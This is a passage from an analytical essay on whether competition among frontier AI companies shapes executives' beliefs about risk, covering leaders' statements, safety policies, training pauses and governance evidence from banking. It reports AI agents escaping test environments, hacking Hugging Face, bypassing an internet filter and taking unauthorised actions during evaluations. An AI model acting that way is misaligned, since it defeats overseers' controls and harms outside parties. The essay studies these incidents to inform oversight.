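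Altman's tone changed more. In 2023 he urged US senators to create an agency to license powerful AI, but in 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. The shift could reflect denial of the risk, but it could also reflect a change of mind about regulation.

Musk seems to have become more willing to accept the danger. When xAI launched a new model in July 2025, he said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him.

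In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Mowshowitz thought Amodei had still affirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. We would expect this combination of alarm and racing if rewards alone were driving executives' behavior.

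### Leaders who see less danger

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. In 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, including that it was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

If pressure from rivals made executives play down danger, the calmest leaders should be those with the most to lose by falling behind. Huang doesn't fit this pattern well, because Nvidia sells chips to many of the racing companies and profits whichever of them wins. An interest in AI's general success explains his optimism at least as well as competitive pressure does. Zuckerberg made his remark years before Meta's most intense efforts to catch up, so that race can't have caused it. By July 2026, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was warning of "unprecedented social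 and safety risks".

### The employees' statement

Zhao's warning accompanied *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They were concerned that automating AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

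Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Researchers who see people at rival companies sign may come to think those companies would slow down too, even if their own view of the technology hasn't changed.

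The employees described how rewards can drive people to race even when they see the danger. However, people are bad at noticing when they have persuaded themselves of something, and anyone who had talked themselves out of worrying would have had little reason to sign. Many thousands of the companies' other employees did not sign. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, of whom 267 were anonymous. Those people could not have signed to improve their public image, which makes their concern more credible.

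Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the statement wasn't a protest against management.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards kept going because they expected a competitor to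 speed ahead if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

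Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they seem to agree about the danger. Giving up a job in a booming industry is stronger evidence of belief than an interview, though only of Coxon's own belief. Departures like this can also change a company's outlook without anyone changing their mind, because if the most worried researchers leave, those who remain will be less worried on average.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, days earlier.

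In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies on 12 September to slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors. The other was an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

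Amodei also explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so he compared using them to study alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn much more about what can go wrong from current models, and that an extra year or two of studying them before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

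This is a reasonable argument about technical research. But Amodei also wanted time for public deliberation, which could have begun in 2023 without better models. His change of view also suits Anthropic. A pause in 2023 would have left the company behind OpenAI. By September 2026 it was winning the race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Tournament models predict that a leader will prefer a less risky contest.

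But rivals who were behind also agreed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Hassabis gave his support the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But a company gives up little by endorsing a joint slowdown until it has to slow down, and each company would benefit if its rivals slowed down.

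David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, writing that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed giving them an antitrust exemption or creating an approval process in return. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

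A company that expects its rivals to carry on may refuse to slow down alone and still believe its own warnings, like the players in Tan's race, so a refusal does not necessarily mean the warnings are insincere. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a similar, earlier argument from Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

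Sacks's challenge is stronger if the leading companies slow down together, because fewer rivals are then close enough to replace them. Amodei had already said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

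### Can the right choices make the risk very small?

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of AI depends heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether developers lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He concluded that the right choices could make the risks very small, though never zero.

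The managers March and Shapira studied also believed they could improve the odds, so Amodei's essay shows the kind of confidence that the perceived-control route predicts. But he wrote that he had held this view before Anthropic existed, so it is unclear whether competition produced or strengthened it.

He may also be right. Careful engineering has made flying extremely safe, and Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most problems with today's AI systems in practice. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from crashes, and people might not have the chance to learn from losing control of a superintelligent system.

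Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". It assumes that other companies will copy the good safety practices of a successful one. For example, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An executive following this strategy has good reason to want to believe that careful companies can control the danger, though the belief may still be true.

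Amodei's view is compatible with Hubinger's much gloomier one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if companies make the right choices and 30 percent if they don't. Someone who thinks companies have a two-in-three chance of choosing well would put the overall risk at about 11 percent, and someone who thinks the chance is nine in ten would put it at about 4 percent. Both could truthfully say that the right choices make the risk very small. An interviewer could detect growing faith in control only by asking how likely companies are to make those choices.

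Confidence in one company is also not enough. If each of five companies independently has a 90 percent chance of choosing well, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. If one bad choice is enough to raise the chance of catastrophe to 30 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 13 percent.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise depends on a belief that competition could distort. If every successful release made an executive more confident, they might never stop, even if they meant to keep their word.

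### Why the warnings grew louder in 2026

Leaders' public alarm grew in 2026 while their companies were competing intensely, the opposite of what would be expected if competition simply led them to deny the risk. The simplest explanation is that they saw new evidence. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Altman called July's hacking incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many other people also grew more alarmed as details of the incident emerged.

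Coxon's resignation can't explain why the leaders first called for pacing, since Amodei had signed the employees' statement and Altman had publicly discussed a slowdown in July. It may help explain the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared four days after Coxon's posts.

The companies also had commercial and political reasons to speak up. The US government had improvised AI regulation twice that summer, according to Axios' July *Behind the Curtain* column (2026), so the companies had a chance to influence what came next. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic and notes that Amodei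 wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale.

Strategic explanations are difficult to rely on because they fit almost anything an executive says, whether a warning or a reassurance. They explain the remedies that leaders propose better than they explain the warnings. For example, Altman published his 2015 warning before OpenAI existed, and Musk expressed his fear of DeepMind in private.

It is harder to say whether rivalry has changed the leaders' beliefs. Nobody has published private estimates that these leaders made, over several years, of the likelihood of one clearly defined outcome. Even with such estimates, researchers would need to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of new evidence. Public statements can't show whether Amodei or Altman would be more worried if they had no competitors.

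Rivalry may also have affected their beliefs about other competitors, particularly China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei hasn't fully supported his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. For example, Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so much less. Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

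## How frontier AI companies have made safety decisions under competition

A company that delays an AI model can lose customers and researchers to a rival, so its decisions are better evidence of how seriously it takes risk than its chief executive's warnings. If research on other competitors applies to AI, we would expect companies just behind the leader to take the most risk. We would also expect companies to lower their standards when a rival does, and to judge safety less strictly when a release is due. The prediction about companies just behind the leader is harder to test because a leader with a close rival may also cut precautions.

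These are predictions about behaviour, but AI companies often publish reasons for their safety decisions. Those reasons offer some evidence of whether the companies think the danger has shrunk or only think their own caution achieves less.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

Most frontier AI companies publish a policy stating which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the policy, Anthropic could loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

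Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first addressed ordinary competitors in version 2, published in October 2024. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards are much less effective unless every relevant company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

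OpenAI added a similar clause two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

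OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would stop two companies that both adopted it from undercutting each other. But both could still lower their safeguards almost to the level of a third company that hadn't adopted it. The condition about overall risk is also weaker if several companies apply it separately. If four companies each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and each decides that its increase isn't meaningful, together they add about 2 points.

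Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from models other companies have already released. This comparison is an ordinary part of the assessment, so the clause's conditions don't seem to apply.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped the promise in its policy to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. In this third version of the policy, it also separated the steps it would take whatever other companies did from stronger ones it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

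Anthropic did retain a narrower promise to delay development if it has a significant lead, until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or has used up the lead. This is close to what the tournament models predict, since a company can be more careful while it is ahead. However, losing the lead would not make the AI model any less dangerous.

These companies justified their clauses by arguing that their own restraint would achieve less if rivals carried on. That argument is about how much risk one company adds by continuing, and none of them said that AI had become less dangerous. The policies are therefore better evidence that competition changes what companies think caution can achieve than that it makes them see less danger overall. But the argument also suits a company that wants to continue, so its executives have a motive to believe it.

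The dates fit the prediction that companies copy a lowered standard, although companies facing the same problem may have reached the same answer independently. Companies have also copied stricter practices. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. It also matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access, and in November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with four outside organisations.

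### Judgements made close to a release

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for its staff.

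When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, the news site The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was improving its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up. The pace of releases was thus affecting how the company tested, although faster tests can be just as good and OpenAI kept slower expert reviews alongside them.

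In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by insiders with access to systems that process model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Protecting a model from the engineers who work on it is very hard, and Anthropic may have decided on technical grounds that the old standard was too demanding. But people may also find it easier to criticise a demanding rule when they are about to release a product.

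*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It had also paused training the week before, so releasing a flawed model would have been unusually embarrassing.

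### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

After its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

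OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The framework's wording arguably allowed this, because a company can specify a safeguard before showing that it works.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical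 level, and the company released GPT-6 Astra soon afterward.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Competition can evidently reward some caution, at least when customers and politicians are worried.

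OpenAI paused again after its new controls failed. In August it had said that a single compromised program could not give a model unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

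OpenAI had recorded what it expected its safeguards to do, which is unusually direct evidence of how much control the company believed it had. The network restrictions failed within weeks of the August announcement. But engineers at a company without rivals could have missed the same gap, so the incident doesn't show that competition had made OpenAI too confident.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that other agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI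 said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

| Decision | Trigger | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating | GPT-6 Astra in early September |
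| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Claude Opus 5.5 in September |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | An agent reaches the internet on 20 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, then releases GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run from November to January | No incident | Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, before Anthropic announced the delay |

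In the first three cases, the companies treated a close call as a warning, as people tend to do when it looks like a disaster that almost happened. But they stopped only after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI moved some way toward this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

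A pause may also suit a company for reasons unrelated to safety. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) includes among the cynical explanations a shortage of computing power and a wish to cut spending before going public. Outsiders would find these hard to rule out. OpenAI, however, argues that its pauses hurt its competitive position and that a company holding back alone can lose ground, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

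OpenAI also decided not to go public in 2026, although Nolan had reported in September that both companies were preparing to do so. Staying private frees a company from some of the pressure for short-term results that Stein models. But companies also postpone share sales for ordinary financial reasons, so this decision is weak evidence of caution.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay Amodei announced in November 2026 is the best example of a company slowing down before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

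Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. However, OpenAI's pauses since the summer may have reduced how far Anthropic would fall behind by slowing down.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay, which is consistent with the first commenter's suggestion but doesn't establish it, since companies can work on several models at once.

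Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, the rule would keep the newest one out of this research about 15 percent of the time. If it trained one every month, that would rise to nearly half. A fixed wait therefore restrains a company more as AI development speeds up, which is when Amodei thinks restraint matters most.

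Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that events sometimes force its decisions. A fair test of Amodei's claim would also have to count the precautions Anthropic rejected that would have required sacrifices, and outsiders rarely hear about those.

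### An outside view of Anthropic's judgement

In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

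METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company and an outsider can agree about the risk from today's model and still disagree widely about the risk from the next one. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something terrible, to be capable of it and to get past the safeguards. The company might put each chance at 10 percent, for an overall risk of 0.1 percent. The outsider might put the chance of an attempt at 20 percent, of capability at 1 percent and of getting past the safeguards at 50 percent, which also gives 0.1 percent. If a new model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and the other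 chances stay the same, the company's estimate rises to 0.5 percent and the outsider's to 5 percent.

METR's doubts concern a company's confidence in its own safeguards, which might be the belief that competition distorts most easily. But engineers may overrate their safeguards even without rivals. To find out whether competition adds to this overconfidence, METR would need to review similar reports from companies under less pressure, or from Anthropic when its lead was larger.

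### Do followers take more risks?

Google's response to ChatGPT somewhat supports the prediction about rank. Google had built similar technology but held it back. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation, CNBC reported. By January, according to The New York Times, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

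Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023. Bloomberg later reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled colleagues whose risk evaluation found that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

This compares Google with itself before and after it fell behind, much as Genakos and Pagliero did with weightlifters. "Recalibrate" also suggests that Google's leaders chose to accept more risk rather than that they perceived less of it. But their new rival, ChatGPT, also gave them new evidence about the danger. A huge number of people used it early on without a major disaster, which could reasonably have lowered anyone's estimate of the risk. Google was also worried about harmful answers and its reputation, not human extinction.

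Later evidence is mixed. Elon Musk's xAI, which was trying to catch up, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a safety report until August. Also in July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. But Google also took weeks to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped several performance rankings when it came out in March 2025. OpenAI was also one of the leaders, with a close rival, when it rushed the tests of GPT-4o.

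OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two leading companies to reveal training pauses in the summer of 2026, while Google had fallen behind again by August, according to Siegler. This fits the prediction about rank, but developers of the most capable models also have the most reason to pause. Agents at both companies had just acted without authorisation, and a company whose models can't escape a test environment has less reason to stop.

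Some followers may stop competing for first place. Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with other companies leading. This is easier for them than for most because both companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why a handful of companies can't settle the question

Suppose a researcher ranked five companies by technical position and by safety record. There would be a 1 in 120 chance of the two rankings matching exactly by coincidence, and counting results with up to two pairs of companies in the opposite order would raise that to about 12 percent. People often disagree about who is ahead, so a small change in how the researcher measured position could create or remove the pattern.

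Even a perfect correlation between falling behind and recklessness would not show that falling behind makes a company reckless. Anthropic and xAI differ in their founders, staff, customers and views of AI, as well as their competitive position. A company may also fall behind because it is careful, or attract better researchers because it takes safety seriously. Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, but the danger also changes over that time as its models become more capable.

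The companies also react to one another and to the same events. The July breach alarmed the whole industry, so the pauses that followed are not independent evidence. In a better test, competitive pressure would change for only some companies, and for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a court ruling that removed one company's main rival.

Outsiders also learn mostly about decisions companies choose to disclose. If one company announces every pause and another cancels a dangerous training run without telling anyone, the first will look more careful.

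## Checks inside the company

Directors, risk officers and employees see many decisions that outsiders never hear about, so they may be able to stop a dangerous one. They can also correct or overrule an executive who underrates the danger, whereas pay rules mainly change the reward for winning. Most of the evidence comes from banks and other listed companies, and it more often shows how people behaved than what they believed.

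### Independent directors

After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules required most listed American companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) used this change to test whether such boards restrain overconfident chief executives. They identified these executives with a version of Malmendier and Tate's stock option measure.

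An earlier draft, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014), covers about 22,000 company-years between 1992 and 2012. Before the law, more confident chief executives invested more than others in their industry. Afterwards, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, or by 63 percent when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. The companies' shares also became less risky, and their market value rose relative to their assets.

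The general rise in caution after the technology crash of 2000 is unlikely to explain these changes. They were concentrated in companies that did not already meet the law's requirements, and the law made no significant difference at companies whose chief executives were in the least confident quarter. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of independent directors, though, because the law also brought tougher audits and heavier penalties for fraud.

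Average overconfidence stayed fairly stable over the period, so the boards seem to have restrained these executives without changing their minds. That is encouraging if competition distorts beliefs in ways that are hard to correct through argument.

But directors who answer to shareholders may not protect anyone else. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found in *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012) that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally did worse in the 2008 crisis. Boards may also want a bold chief executive, as in Goel and Thakor's model. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), Banerjee, Dai and colleagues found that mature, low-risk companies tended to promote overconfident executives and benefited from it. A board could therefore have to restrain an executive it chose for being bold.

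### Risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives and its risk committee met often. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed. The final version, published in 2013, found that these banks also had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during the crisis, with tail risk measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year.

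Strong controls may have made these banks cautious, or the banks may have chosen strong controls because they were already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate these explanations by following the same banks over time and by using changes at similar banks to predict each bank's score. These methods rule out a lasting difference in caution between banks as the explanation. They are less convincing if something else, such as a warning from regulators, led many banks to strengthen their controls and cut their risks at the same time.

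The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stricter test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel et al., 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and weak evidence suggested that the officers increased it.

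The study covered only 94 banks, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and other new rules were also reducing risk across the industry. But the two findings are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power risk managers had, while the later study measured whether a bank had a risk manager. A bank can comply with the law by appointing a risk officer whom the chief executive ignores.

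Having a risk officer may even lead a company to take more risk. In research cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to take more risk with derivatives. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something risky. Something similar could happen at an AI company. If a new safety team halves the danger of each launch, but the chief executive is so reassured that the company launches three times as often, the total danger rises by about half.

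### Deferred bonuses and clawbacks

Since the financial crisis, British and European regulators have made banks delay part of senior staff's bonuses for years, and cancel the money or reclaim it after payment (a "clawback") if serious problems emerge. The rules are meant to reduce the reward for success that comes from taking risks, and to make bankers think further ahead.

There is some evidence that pay rules work. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that British banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis after Britain introduced its pay code. More chief executives also left voluntarily, so the code may have changed who ran the banks as well as how the banks behaved. Regulators were tightening other banking rules at the time, so it is hard to attribute these changes to the pay code alone.

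In a laboratory experiment by Qun Harris and colleagues, clawbacks reduced risk-taking, but the effect weakened when participants had to reach a performance target to earn a bonus (*How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?*, 2018). A race between companies sets a similar target, because the company that comes second may earn very little.

Clawbacks also depend on the executive seeing the danger. Suppose a chief executive will lose a $10 million bonus if a product causes a disaster. The clawback's expected cost to them is $300,000 if they think the chance of a disaster is 3 percent, but only $10,000 if they think it is 0.1 percent. The bank chiefs who kept their shares until the crisis had far more to lose than a bonus, but that didn't save their banks.

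If the disaster would destroy the company, its deferred shares would become worthless anyway, so a clawback would add little to the executive's loss. If a rival is about to launch something equally dangerous, the executive could lose the deferred pay whether or not they launch. The penalty then has no effect on the decision, just as the size of the disaster has none in Tan's model.

Founders' fortunes make the problem worse. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. Even the remaining fifth would be worth more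 than 200 times Amodei's 2025 pay, so the threat of losing a year's bonus would hardly matter. Money may not be the main motive either, since Altman was in the AI race in 2023 even though he told US senators that year that he had no equity in OpenAI.

### Imagining failure and inviting dissent

Executives who underrate a danger may judge it more accurately if someone makes them consider how things could go wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in 2010 by asking students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did.

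The experiment didn't show that the students' judgement had improved, since lower confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident before. Advocates of premortems often cite a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The study didn't show that the extra reasons would help anyone predict a real failure. Klein's method is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it is limited.

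Researchers have tested assigned dissent more thoroughly. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's plan than when they relied on the plan alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when one was told to disagree. The debating study suggests that assigned critics may come to believe part of their own case. Their colleagues still know the role was assigned, though, and can discount what they say.

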